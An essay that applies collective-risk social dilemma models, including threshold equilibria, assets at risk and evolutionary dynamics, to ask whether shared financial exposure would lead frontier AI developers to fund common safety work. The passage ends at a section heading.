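# Collective-risk dilemmas with wealth at stake: would exposing AI developers to shared losses make them invest in shared safety?

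## The collective-risk dilemma and the question of stakes

A collective-risk dilemma is a game in which a group must raise a fixed amount, and each member may lose its own money if the group raises too little. Researchers devised it with climate change in mind, but it also describes, at least roughly, a problem among the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Suppose five such developers can each pay towards safety work that would protect them all, such as a dependable test for whether a model is hiding its aims from the people who oversee it. Each would rather the other four paid. If too few pay, a disaster may follow that would ruin all five, including those who paid. The question is whether they would pay more readily if each had more to lose.

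Intuition says yes. But "more to lose" can mean several quite different things, and they do not all bear on the same decision.

### Public goods, free-riding and thresholds

The test for hidden aims would be a public good. Economists define such a good by two features, which have little to do with whether a government or a private firm supplies it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Public Goods*). Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, finds both features in the tools of alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend). One firm's use of such a tool leaves just as much of it for everyone else, and once the tool is out, rivals can copy or reverse-engineer it, so its maker has trouble earning anything from it.

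This is not true of all safety work. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, observes that a developer whose chatbot stops inventing facts has a better product to sell, so competition alone should fund much of that research. Work to prevent rare catastrophes does not reliably bring that advantage. Shared safety investment here means spending or restraint by one developer that lowers a risk borne by all of them, and the hard case is investment that customers will not reward.

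Free-riding means enjoying a good while leaving others to provide it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, it is tempting when each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member would probably lose more than they gain by contributing, and one member's decision has little effect on what the others do. A member can then reason that if the others contribute, the good will be provided anyway, and if they don't, contributing alone won't produce it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI safety and adds that the incentive to free-ride persists even when everyone agrees that a measure would benefit them all.

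A second cause of low spending is often confused with free-riding. Much of the harm from AI would fall on people outside the industry, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as an ordinary market failure, in which the cost of making a product excludes part of its cost to society. The collective-risk dilemma concerns only what the developers themselves stand to lose, so five developers could solve it and still spend less than the public would want.

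Group size matters too. In a passage the encyclopedia quotes, David Hume said that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each sees that the project fails if he drops out, but that a thousand people will each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. A group of five developers is much closer in size to the two neighbours than to the thousand people.

Hume's meadow also suggests why thresholds matter. A threshold public good is provided only if total contributions reach a set level. For example, a dam protects nobody from flooding if it spans only half the river. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* places the collective-risk dilemma in this class, since the group either meets its target or fails. With a threshold, a player can be pivotal, meaning that its contribution determines whether the group reaches the target. The free rider's argument fails for a pivotal player,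 who may do best by contributing if the loss averted is worth more than the contribution.

Such reasoning can settle at what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known model of failed cooperation, each player does better by not cooperating whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is the one where nobody cooperates, though all would prefer that everyone did. A game with a threshold may have several equilibria, some far better than others, and which one the players reach then depends largely on what they expect of each other.

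### The game and its notation

Manfred Milinski and colleagues set out the game in 2008, in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*. Six players with €40 each had ten rounds in which to bring together €120. If they managed it, each took home whatever he or she had not contributed; if they fell short, each risked losing that remainder. Four features in combination marked the game off from older ones:

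1. Players decide repeatedly before the outcome becomes clear.
2. Nobody gets a contribution back, even if the group fails.
3. Nobody knows what the public good, here the prevention of a disaster, is really worth.
4. Each player's remaining private money is at risk if the group misses the target.

AI developers fit this description fairly well. They decide how much to spend on safety with each new model, they cannot recover the engineers' time or the computing power if the effort falls short, and nobody can convincingly estimate the value of preventing a catastrophe. It is less clear whether they share the fourth feature, having their own wealth at stake if the effort fails.

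Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Solving the collective-risk social dilemma with risky assets*, added a second kind of wealth to study what happens when players have more at risk than the money they brought. Their example is a group of farmers beside a river that floods. If the farmers build a dam, they enjoy the harvest. If they fail, the flood may take the harvest and also their houses, fields and stock. The harvest corresponds to the endowment of the basic game, and the houses, fields and stock correspond to the stake, or asset at risk.

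In their notation a group has N players, and each decides once whether to contribute a fixed amount c. The group succeeds if at least T of them do. Each player has an endowment b, larger than c, and a further asset a. If fewer than T contribute, then with probability r, the risk of loss, every player loses both b and a. A player's expected payoff, leaving out the value of an asset that survives, is then:

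| | At least T players contribute | Fewer than T contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Player who contributes | b − c | (1 − r)b − ra − c |
| Player who does not | b | (1 − r)b − ra |

For example, suppose a group of five players needs three contributors, with b = 100, c = 10 and r = 0.2. These are the proportions in one of Chen and colleagues' main examples. If three players contribute, each of them ends with 90 and the two free riders with 100. If only two contribute and there is no further asset, the expected payoffs are 80 for free riders and 70 for contributors. Giving every player an additional asset of 100 lowers these expected payoffs to 60 and 50 but leaves the successful group's payoffs unchanged.

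The simplified game drops the ten rounds, so players can no longer watch what the others do and respond. The payoffs also differ slightly, but only for contributors in groups that fail. In the laboratory game, an unlucky contributor loses only what is left after contributing and ends with nothing, whereas in the table the same player loses the full b on top of c and ends below zero. Researchers still use the framework. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026), for example, keeps the endowment, the fixed contribution and the threshold, and lets the risk vary from one round to the next.

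### What "more to lose" can mean

In the original game, the stake is the unspent endowment, so a player who contributes more has less left to lose. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is the value of its AI business. Commercial success raises that value, which gives the developer a stronger reason for caution, but it may also raise the reward for pressing ahead of everyone else.

Chen and colleagues' further asset is a cleaner way to raise the stake because it increases what a player loses if the group fails without changing the cost of contributing or the reward for success.

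Under individual liability, by contrast, a developer loses wealth only for harm it caused. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning liable even without proof of negligence. Such a law gives a developer good reason to make its own models safe but little reason to help a rival do the same, since it might even gain if the rival were ruined.

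Under the opposite arrangement, a collective contingency, a player's wealth depends on whether the group succeeds, whoever caused the failure. A rival's carelessness then costs every developer money, so giving the rival a safety tool starts to look like a way to protect one's own assets. But developers are again tempted to free-ride, because when the group fails, a developer that paid its share loses the same assets as one that paid nothing. A larger collective contingency gives each developer more to lose, but unlike larger individual liability, which is a familiar deterrent, it may still leave each one hoping that the others will prevent the loss.

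Some proposals combine individual liability with a collective contingency. Friedman would require a developer that causes a catastrophe to pay first, as far as it can, and would then require the other developers to cover the rest. This is because any single developer is likely to be judgment-proof in a large enough disaster, meaning that its possible liabilities exceed what it owns.

It also matters whether an exposure already exists or someone has arranged it. Developers are already exposed to shared losses to some extent. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms whose profits both end permanently after a single disaster, with no law or contract needed to link them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a similar exposure to prospective shareholders in October 2026. According to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include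 possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), its filing warned that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could hurt it, even if its own models were not the cause.

Arranged exposure would add to this. Each developer might post a bond that it forfeits if the group fails, or all might join a common insurance pool and pay when any member causes a disaster. Catastrophe bonds work the other way round. In the scheme described in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, outside investors would take over a developer's extreme losses in return for a high yield, which leaves the developer with less at stake. Ordinary insurance also shifts losses away from the firm, though perhaps not the largest ones. Anthropic states in the same filing, quoted in Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity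 to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Developers are already exposed to some losses when they decide how much to spend on safety, so the case for exposing them to more depends on what the additional exposure would change. It can only work if somebody is left to collect. Forfeiting a bond would matter a great deal after an accident that costs billions and leaves courts and companies standing, but not after the extinction that Anthropic's filing also mentions, because the developers would already have lost everything.

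### The symbols applied to AI developers

N should count every developer who could cause the disaster or help to prevent it. It looks like the easiest of the six quantities to estimate because only a few companies train the most capable models, but it may also include companies in other countries and latecomers who never joined any agreement.

T is much harder to estimate, because it depends on the danger. Trout fears that one careless developer could devastate the industry. If so, every developer must take care, and T equals N. If instead what's needed is an alignment tool that anyone can adopt, one firm's work might be enough, and T could be as low as one. In both cases, success in the game depends only on how many developers contribute, though a contribution from the leading developer probably matters more than one from the fifth-ranked.

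The contribution c may be money for outside researchers, published research, staff, computing power or delay. The encyclopedia's entry on free riders distinguishes contributions of resources from contributions of restraint, such as limiting pollution. Delay is a form of restraint. Fudenberg and Koh call full-speed development "racing". "Pacing" means holding capabilities back so that safety work can keep up, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, advocated it in September 2026. A published method is useful to rivals even if none of them publishes anything in return, whereas a pause by one developer may achieve very little if the others carry on.

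A developer that invests in safety also gives up more than the money it spends. Friedman (2025) argues in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that a firm that moves computing power and capital from capabilities to safety risks losing ground to rivals that do not. The developer's total loss therefore depends on how many others invest too, whereas in the basic game the cost of contributing, c, is the same whatever the others do.

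The natural reading of b is the profit a developer will earn from AI if no disaster comes, and the asset a is whatever else it would lose in one. A diversified technology company has other businesses that a disaster might harm. A company that only does AI has little to lose beyond b unless a bond or a pool puts more at stake, and limited liability mostly protects the private fortunes of its founders and investors.

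That leaves r, the chance of loss once developers have done too little about safety. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI causes an extinction-level event. That figure is an estimate of the overall chance of disaster, including futures in which developers do enough, so r could be far higher. Because nobody knows r, the 2026 paper on risk uncertainty draws it at random between 0 and 1 and includes players who pay to find out its value before they decide.

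A single probability of loss, r, may also not be enough. In Chen and colleagues' game, players lose the endowment and the further asset together. A real accident might trigger the forfeiture of a bond but leave the AI business intact, or it might provoke a public backlash that destroys the business without meeting the terms for forfeiting the bond. A developer deciding what to pay for shared safety would have to weigh those two probabilities separately.

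## What equilibrium analysis says about larger stakes

In Chen and colleagues' game, a larger stake can change a developer's decision only when exactly T − 1 of the other players contribute. In every other case, the developer's choice doesn't affect whether the group succeeds. Contributing then costs c and changes nothing else, so the developer does better to keep the money, however much is at stake.

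If exactly T − 1 others do contribute, the player is pivotal. Contributing now secures b − c. Refusing leaves (1 − r)b − ra on average, which is the same as b − r(a + b). The player therefore contributes if

r(a + b) ≥ c,

where r(a + b) is the expected loss that the contribution averts.

### From free-riding to coordination

Suppose the earlier group still has five players, needs three contributors, and has b = 100 and c = 10, but the risk of loss is only 5%. With no further asset at stake, failure costs each player 5 on average. Nobody would pay 10 to avoid that, even if their contribution decided whether the group succeeded, so the only equilibrium is that nobody contributes.

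If every player has an asset of 200, failure costs each of them 15 on average, and a second equilibrium appears in which exactly three players contribute. Each contributor ends with 90 and would expect only 85 after withdrawing. The two free riders each end with 100, and either would lose 10 by contributing.

The change comes at an asset of 100, where r(a + b) equals c. With no asset, failure costs the group 25 on average and three contributions cost 30, so even a planner who cared about all five players would accept the risk. Once the asset passes 20, the group would gain from three contributions, but no single player gains by making one until the asset reaches 100. Between those values the problem is free-riding, which a large enough stake removes. Above 100 the players face a coordination problem, in which three of them would willingly contribute if each could count on the other two.

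For a player who cares about average payoffs, only the product of risk and wealth at stake matters, so a rarer disaster requires a larger stake. If the risk were 0.5% instead of 5%, each player would need a total of 2,000 at stake, twenty times the endowment, before a pivotal contribution was worth making.

The source of the wealth also matters. Suppose the contribution is a delay that costs a developer a tenth of its AI profits. At a 5% risk, the condition then reduces to a ≥ b, meaning the developer needs at least as much at risk outside its AI business as inside it. If the AI business doubles in value, the delay costs twice as much and the developer needs twice the outside stake. A developer whose wealth comes only from AI therefore never has enough at stake to justify the delay, however rich it becomes.

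### The equilibrium in which nobody contributes

The equilibrium with no contributors remains when the second one appears. With an asset of 200, a player who contributes alone expects 75 instead of 85, because one contribution out of a required three leaves the risk unchanged. With an asset of 1,000, the same player expects 35 instead of 45. The larger stake makes failure much worse for everyone, but contributing alone still lowers that player's expected payoff by 10.

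This is an old result in the theory of threshold public goods. In *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) analysed the case in which each person may make one fixed contribution, and found that the efficient number of contributors is always an equilibrium. In *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, Nöldeke and Peña (2020) show that, without refunds, nobody contributing is also an equilibrium whenever the threshold is more than one and less than the whole group. They express the cost of contributing as a fraction of the good's value. In the collective-risk game that fraction is c/[r(a + b)], so raising the stake has the same effect as lowering the cost. Nobody contributing remains an equilibrium, because a lone contribution is wasted however little it costs.

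The original laboratory game has the same structure. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, prove that in equilibrium the group gives either nothing or exactly the target, and that when it reaches the target, no player gives more than the risk of loss times the endowment of 40. The six players can therefore raise the required 120 only if the risk is at least one half. Giving nothing is an equilibrium at every level of risk. If each player also had an outside asset of 40 to lose, the minimum risk would fall to one quarter by the same reasoning, but giving nothing would still be an equilibrium.

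*Challenging Conventional Wisdom* (Waichman, Requate and colleagues, 2019) points out that nobody contributing remains an equilibrium because no player can afford to bear the whole burden alone. But if the rules let one player make all three contributions in the five-player example, that player would pay 30 to avert an expected loss of r(a + b), which is worth doing once the asset reaches 500. Beyond that point, nobody contributing is no longer an equilibrium. So a large enough stake can rule out that outcome when the shared investment is something one rich company could fund by itself, such as a test for hidden aims, but not when safety requires restraint from several companies, because no developer can slow down on another's behalf.

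Refunds help somewhat. Palfrey and Rosenthal compared contribution rules with and without refunds and found that, where players contribute at random, each equilibrium without a refund has a counterpart with a refund in which the expected number of contributors is higher. A developer's promise to delay a new model only if enough rivals promise the same works much like a refund, because the developer gives up nothing if too few rivals agree. Everyone might still decline, but fear of wasting a contribution would no longer be a reason to.

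### How sure a player must be

A player rarely knows what the others will do. Let the player think there is some probability of being pivotal. Contributing is worthwhile if that probability times r(a + b) is at least c, so the player must believe that it is at least c/[r(a + b)]. For the five-player example:

| Further asset, a | Expected loss from failure, r(a + b) | Probability of being pivotal needed to contribute | Expected payoff if nobody contributes |
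|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | none is high enough | 95 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.00 | 90 |
| 200 | 15 | 0.67 | 85 |
| 500 | 30 | 0.33 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 0.18 | 45 |

The best argument for large stakes from equilibrium analysis is that contributing can be worthwhile even for those who are unsure they are needed. Each contributor must be almost certain of being needed if the stake is just big enough to create the good equilibrium, but can have considerable doubt if it is several times bigger.

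The third column shows how likely a player must think it is that exactly two of the other four will contribute, which is different from confidence that the others will contribute. A player who expects too few contributions thinks their own will be wasted, and one who expects many thinks the group will manage without it. Suppose a player believes that each of the other four will contribute independently with the same probability. The chance that exactly two do so is highest when that probability is one half, and even then it is only 0.375. With an asset of 200, that chance must be 0.67 for contributing to be worthwhile, so no belief of this kind is enough. The good equilibrium exists at that stake, but players can reach it only if they have some idea of which three will contribute.

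The asset must be worth at least about 433 for contributing to make sense to players who have no such idea. If it is worth 1,000, a player contributes when each of the others contributes with a probability between about 22% and 78%. If all five contribute with a probability of 78%, none can gain by changing strategy alone, and the group succeeds about 92% of the time. The same equation describes mixed states in large populations where players copy whoever does well.

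Nöldeke and Peña prove that if the threshold stays fixed, such players do worse as the group grows. In the best equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, both the chance of success and the expected payoff fall. Past a certain size, the only such equilibrium may be the one where nobody contributes. An industry with five leading developers is therefore in a better position than one with fifty, at the same stake per company.

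### Who will contribute

There are ten ways to choose three contributors from five players. All ten are equilibria at an asset of 200, and every player prefers the ones in which they don't contribute. In each equilibrium, a contributor ends up with 10 less than a non-contributor, however large the stake is. Huynh and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the original game, where, whenever the risk is below 100%, whoever gives less earns more than the others in the same group, whether or not the group succeeds.

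A larger stake therefore doesn't change the dispute over who contributes, but it increases the loss if the players never settle it. With an asset of 200, a player who would otherwise have contributed loses 5 if the group never agrees, compared with 45 when the asset is 1,000. The larger loss may push the players towards agreement. It may also reward the first two who convincingly refuse to contribute, because the other three are then all needed and have much more to lose by holding out.

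Suppose the five decide one after another and each sees the earlier choices. If everyone reasons correctly, the first two refuse and the last three contribute, which rules out the outcome in which nobody contributes. Erev and Rapoport (1990), in *Provision of Step-Level Public Goods*, ran a game that also had five players and required three contributions. Groups deciding in sequence did significantly better than groups deciding simultaneously and in private. Groups also did better when players learned only of earlier refusals than when they learned only of earlier contributions. This fits the theory quite well, because a player who has seen two others refuse knows that every remaining contribution is necessary.

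Communication is another way to settle who contributes. *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes, 1983) reports experiments in which groups allowed to communicate named exactly as many contributors as they needed and always obtained the good. Groups that could not communicate fell short 35% of the time, and slightly more than half of those that succeeded had too many contributors. The experimenters attribute the communicating groups' success to each named person knowing that their contribution was critical. In the table's terms, naming the contributors raises their probability of being pivotal towards 1, at which point a modest stake is enough. An agreement among developers on who does what could therefore be as effective as increasing the stake several-fold.

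Unequal stakes can also determine who contributes. If three of the five players have an asset of 200 and the other two have none, only those three can contribute in equilibrium, since failure would cost the others less than contributing. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues (2024) note in *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* that when players can choose how much to give, the game has an equal-split equilibrium and a continuum of equilibria with unequal shares. A player's possible loss limits the share that others can leave to it. Waichman and colleagues designed a version in which three players would lose 90% of their remaining money in a disaster and three would lose 60%. For players who care only about average payoffs, the group can reach its €120 target only if the first three give €24 each and the others €16 each.

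Rivals can most safely leave it to the company with the most to lose to fund shared safety. A developer therefore has a reason to resist having its own stake raised, even if it would like everyone else's to go up.

### When one contributor is enough, and when all are needed

If T is one, a single contribution protects everyone. Diekmann (1985) introduced this game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. If a player expects no one else to volunteer, their own choice decides whether the group is protected, so once r(a + b) exceeds c, there is no equilibrium in which nobody contributes. In principle, a large enough stake guarantees that somebody acts.

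That guarantee holds only if the players know who will volunteer. As *Let George Do It* explains, the game has only one equilibrium in which all players behave alike, and each then volunteers with some probability. By Chen and colleagues' formula for that probability, each player in the five-player example volunteers about 10% of the time when the asset is 200, and 60% of the time nobody does. When the asset is 1,000, each volunteers about 35% of the time, and the chance that nobody does falls to 12%. Disaster becomes much less likely, but the players are no better off. Their expected payoff is 90 in both cases, the same as a player gets by volunteering for certain, because the greater loss in the remaining failures cancels the benefit of having fewer of them.

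When T equals N, everyone must contribute, as in Trout's case of the one careless developer. In the good equilibrium, nobody free-rides and there is no dispute over who should contribute. Every player is pivotal if the rest contribute, so the only question is whether players trust each other to do so. With an asset of 200, each player must believe there is at least a 67% chance that all four others will contribute. If they decide independently, that requires about a 90% chance for each one. An asset of 1,000 lowers this individual chance to about 65%. Nobody contributing remains an equilibrium in all these cases.

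Unequal stakes are far more dangerous when all five players must contribute than when three are enough. The good equilibrium requires r(a + b) to be at least c for every player, so one company with little to lose can rule it out, and raising the stakes of the other four won't restore it. A collective contingency meant to guard against the weakest link has to include the least exposed developer.

### When the risk falls gradually

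The analysis so far has assumed that a single contribution, if it is the right one, can remove the whole risk. Many safety measures probably don't work that way. Each additional test or month of delay may make a disaster somewhat less likely without any single one removing the whole risk.

*Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) studies this case. Each of N players has an endowment E and may give any part of it. In the simplest version, the risk falls linearly from 100% when nobody gives anything to zero when everyone gives everything. A single player would give E/2, and a group would do best if each member did the same. In equilibrium, however, each member gives only E/(N + 1), because the giver bears the full cost but shares the added safety with everyone else. With five players, that is a sixth of the endowment.

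There is no further asset in their model. Adding one takes a few lines of arithmetic that are not in the paper. Let each player have other wealth W, which cannot go towards the shared target but disappears in a disaster along with the rest. If a player gives g and the group gives G in total, the player keeps E + W − g with probability G/(NE). Giving a little more makes that wealth safer, in proportion to E + W − g, and sacrifices money that would have survived, in proportion to G. The two balance when E + W − g = G. If everyone gives the same, G = Ng, and so each gives

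g = (W + E)/(N + 1).

The group would do best if each gave (W + E)/2, or the whole of E if that is less. For five players:

| Other wealth at risk, W | Each player gives | Remaining risk | Best for the group | Remaining risk at the group's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | E/6 | 83% | E/2 | 50% |
| E | E/3 | 67% | E | 0% |
| 2E | E/2 | 50% | E | 0% |
| 5E | E | 0% | E | 0% |

A stake of twice the endowment triples what players give and cuts the risk from 83% to 50%. But doubling the wealth at risk from E to 2E, as in the second row, also doubles the contribution that would be best for the group, so players still give only a third of it. The gap begins to close only after the best contribution reaches E, the whole endowment.

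However, this version has no equilibrium in which nobody gives, because even the first small gift lowers the risk. Hagel and colleagues show that this holds for any risk curve that starts where loss is certain and falls quickly enough at first. The players avoid the deadlock of the threshold game but give too little.

The deadlock and the shortfall can occur together if the initial risk is small. In the example with b = 100 and a 5% risk, suppose that a total of 30 still removes the risk, but that each unit given removes a thirtieth of it. Giving 1 then lowers the probability of loss by 1/600, so a player needs about 600 at risk before giving anything. In the threshold game, 200 was enough for a pivotal player, and the group would want to pay once each member had 120 at risk. The stake therefore has to be considerably larger to have any effect without a threshold, and this is the more relevant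 calculation if developers put the risk of catastrophe at 5%.

Curves between the straight line and the sharp step give results in between. In an example with five players and an S-shaped curve, Hagel and colleagues find that the group does best if each player gives 72% of the endowment, but in equilibrium each gives 44%. With a drop in risk twice as steep, the figures are 64% and 63%, so the conflict between individual and group almost vanishes. The outcome depends on how sharply risk falls around the amount the group is already giving, and larger groups need a steeper drop. Players who dislike uncertainty give substantially more than those who care only about averages, while players who enjoy a gamble give about the same or a little less.

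Other work on public goods reaches similar conclusions. *Binary participation and incremental provision of public goods* extends Palfrey and Rosenthal's game to a good that grows with every participant, though by less each time, and finds that the equilibria without chance moves provide too little of it. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* finds that even when there is a true threshold, enough uncertainty about the good's cost leaves it underprovided in every equilibrium.

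Nobody knows which curve describes AI. The curve for developing a test for hidden aims might be close to a step, because a test that deceptive models can pass is of little use. The curve for slowing down is probably closer to a straight line. If so, a given stake should make developers more willing to fund shared research on such tests than to hold back their own models.

### Harm to people outside the group

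The analysis so far has measured success only by the developers' own losses. Suppose a disaster also does harm H to outsiders. In the threshold example with no further asset, three contributions are worth their cost to society once H reaches just 100, the size of one player's endowment. A pivotal player still refuses to contribute, however large H is, because the player's own expected loss is 5 and contributing costs 10.

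In the same extension of Hagel and colleagues' straight-line model, the two calculations can give very different results. Counting harm to outsiders raises the best contribution from each player from (W + E)/2 to (W + E)/2 + H/(2N), again up to the limit of E. Each player still gives (W + E)/(N + 1), because H is not part of the player's payoff. With five players, no further asset and outside harm of 2.5E, the best contribution rises from a half to three quarters of the endowment, while each player still gives a sixth.

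Putting more of the developers' wealth at risk does not narrow this gap until they reach the limit on what they can contribute. Each additional unit of W raises their contribution by a sixth of a unit, but it also raises the socially best contribution by half a unit, because society has more to protect.

Forfeiting a bond, by contrast, transfers money instead of destroying it, so the best contribution stays at three quarters of the endowment. A regulator could in principle obtain that contribution by setting the bond high enough. In this example, outside harm of 2.5E would require a bond of 3.5E for each player, or 17.5E in all, because every player must stand to lose as much as the developers and the public would lose together. Developers may be unable to pay even a much smaller amount.

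## Evolutionary models with assets at risk

A large enough stake creates a good equilibrium for the group, but the equilibrium where nobody contributes usually remains too. Equilibrium analysis does not settle which of the two the players will reach. Evolutionary models address that question by following a population through many games as players compare results and change their strategies.

### How contributing spreads

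The standard tool is replicator dynamics, a rule under which better-paid strategies spread because other players imitate them. Suppose a very large population contains a share x of contributors, the rest are free riders, and chance sorts everyone into groups of N. The share of contributors then changes at the rate

x(1 − x) × (contributors' average payoff − free riders' average payoff).

The share of contributors, x, rises when contributors earn more on average than free riders and falls when they earn less. Players copy others who earn more, so they don't need to understand the game. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when nearly everyone behaves alike, because few players then meet anyone different to copy.

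Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, applied this rule to the collective-risk dilemma. They argue that rational players in a single game would refuse to contribute, because a free rider always earns more than a contributor in the same group. This overlooks pivotal contributors, who lose by withdrawing. But real decision-makers revise their policies over the years, often after seeing how others have fared, and countries can renegotiate an environmental agreement. For climate policy, this is a reasonable case for studying how behaviour changes over time, and it doesn't depend on the claim about rational players.

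### A tipping point and a stable mixture

In Santos and Pacheco's main example, groups of six need three contributors, each of whom gives a tenth of the endowment, and there is no further asset. Without any risk of loss, contributors die out from every starting point. By their equation, two mixed states appear once the risk passes about 29%. The lower one is an unstable tipping point. Populations with fewer contributors than this decline to none, while those with more move to the upper state, which is stable. When failure means certain loss, the tipping point is at about 12% contributors and the stable state at about 74%.

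The population never reaches full cooperation because free-riding becomes safe before then. When almost everyone contributes, almost every group has more contributors than it needs, so a player who stops contributing loses nothing. A higher threshold raises both the share of contributors needed for cooperation to spread and the share at which it settles.

Smaller groups also did better in Santos and Pacheco's simulations, whether the threshold stayed at two contributors or grew to half the group. They conclude that many local climate agreements may achieve more than one world summit. This advice is less useful to AI developers, because two companies that agree to take care have not made the group smaller if a third company's model could still ruin them both.

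*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) applies the same kind of model to AI. Its players are individual researchers in laboratories and university departments, who follow or ignore an ethical norm at some cost, such as turning down a lucrative project. Here too, small groups make cooperation more likely, as do norms that cost little to follow and a high perceived risk of failure. The assumption that players imitate each other is more plausible for a population of researchers than for a few companies. But a player can lose at most its endowment, and the size of the loss matters only through its product with the risk, so doubling the loss has the same effect as doubling the risk.

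### What a further asset changes

Chen and colleagues removed that ceiling by adding the asset a. A contributor and a free rider earn the same on average when

C(N − 1, T − 1) x^(T − 1) (1 − x)^(N − T) r(a + b) = c,

where C(N − 1, T − 1) is the number of ways to choose T − 1 players from N − 1. Everything before r(a + b) is the probability that a player is pivotal, so mixed states occur where an unsure player would just break even by contributing.

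For Chen and colleagues' example, with five players, a threshold of three, c = 0.1b and r = 0.2, the condition becomes

6x²(1 − x)² × 0.2(a + b) = 0.1b.

Since the chance of being pivotal never exceeds 0.375, a contribution with no further asset at stake averts a loss of at most 0.075b on average. It costs 0.1b, so contributors die out. Two mixed states appear once a exceeds b/3. They lie at equal distances on either side of one half and move apart as the asset grows. With b = 100 and c = 10, and again leaving out the value of an asset that survives:

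| Further asset, a | Tipping point | Stable mixture | Groups missing the target at the stable mixture | Average payoff there | Average payoff if nobody contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | – | – | 80 |
| 100 | 29% | 71% | 14% | 87 | 60 |
| 400 | 15% | 85% | 3% | 89 | 0 |

If a quarter of the population contributes at the start, contributing dies out when the asset is 100 but spreads to 85% of the population when it is 400. Raising the stake therefore has the same effect as recruiting more contributors at the outset. This is the most encouraging result in this literature for anyone who wants to raise stakes, but a larger stake works only if some players already contribute, because otherwise there are no contributors to copy.

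If the asset barely exceeds b/3, both mixed states lie close to one half, so about half of all groups still miss the target, and a small disturbance can push the population below the tipping point. Even with an asset of 400, when 97% of groups reach the target, the average group has 4.2 contributors but needs only three, because nobody knows who else will contribute.

The last two columns of the table bear on whether to put existing wealth at risk. If the players already own the asset and it is safe, everyone free-rides and each player expects 80 besides the asset. Exposing an asset of 100 gains each player about 7 if the population reaches the stable mixture, but costs 20 if contributing dies out. Exposing an asset of 400 gains each player about 9 in the first case and costs 80 in the second. Players who care only about their own average wealth should therefore accept the smaller exposure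 only if they are at least 74% sure of reaching the stable mixture, and the larger one only if they are at least 90% sure. People outside the group have much less reason to hesitate, since every group misses the target without the exposure.

The threshold matters as much as the size of the asset. If one contributor is enough, Chen and colleagues' formulas give a single mixed state, which is stable, so there is no tipping point. In the same example, this state has 29% contributors with an asset of 100 and 44% with an asset of 400. If all five must contribute, the single mixed state is unstable, and everyone eventually contributes if the population starts above it. That tipping point falls from 71% to 56% as the asset rises from 100 to 400, and reaches 50% only with an asset of 700. So if one careless developer can ruin the rest, even a very large stake does little to increase investment in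 safety in an industry where most companies are still careless.

### Chance, and players who move their assets

Replicator dynamics assumes an infinite population, in which chance effects average out. Chen and colleagues also simulated a population of 50 with the same group size, threshold, cost and risk. Each player compares itself with another chosen at random and usually adopts the strategy of whichever did better. Occasionally a player changes strategy at random. The population never settles permanently in one state, so the researchers measured the share of time it spent in each. When players had no further assets, the population consisted mostly of free riders. As the assets grew, contributors were in the majority more of the time, and with large assets the population rarely returned to free-riding.

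Santos and Pacheco saw the same pattern as they raised the risk. They explain that random errors occasionally carry a small population past the tipping point, after which imitation moves it the rest of the way to cooperation. At high risk the starting point no longer mattered in their simulations, so even a group stuck at zero contributions could escape. But the population may fail many times first, and it can keep playing only because every new game begins with full endowments. Developers who lost their companies in the first disaster could not try again.

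Chen and colleagues' other extension lets players protect their assets by moving them between groups. Players are placed on a square grid, and each divides its asset among the five overlapping groups of five it belongs to. The allocation strength determines how strongly players favour groups that met their target in the previous round. At zero, they split the asset equally. At a risk of 20%, a group that failed receives about a third as much as one that succeeded if the strength is 5, and less than a twentieth as much if it is 15.

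Cooperation was never highest when players rewarded successful groups with everything they had. At a 20% risk, contributors vanished if the asset was below 12 in the simulation's units, no matter how players divided it. Above that level, a moderate preference for successful groups produced the most contributors. At a 50% risk, an equal split was best. The pattern held when Chen and colleagues changed the threshold, the cost of contributing and the number of neighbours.

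Snapshots of the grid show why. With an equal split and a low risk, contributors and free riders lose about the same amounts, so free riders keep their advantage. A moderate shift of assets protects clusters of contributors, because the groups around them succeed, while free riders in failing neighbourhoods remain exposed. With an extreme shift, free riders next to contributors can also move nearly all their assets into successful neighbouring groups, so the risk of loss no longer deters them from free riding. A player who can move wealth away from a failing group has less reason to rescue it. For the same reason, investors who spread their holdings may care less about any one company's failure.

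*Averting group failures in collective-risk social dilemmas* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2012) uses a grid model in which the risk of loss falls as contributions approach the target. A sharper drop near the target usually produced more contributors, in line with the equilibrium results for gradual risk. But when a group of five needed nearly everyone to contribute, a very sharp drop led to universal free-riding, while a gentler one allowed contributors to take over. With the sharp drop, a group that just misses the target faces the same risk as one where no one contributed, so contributors at the edge of a cluster don't reduce their risk by coming close.

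### Rich players, late payers and unknown risks

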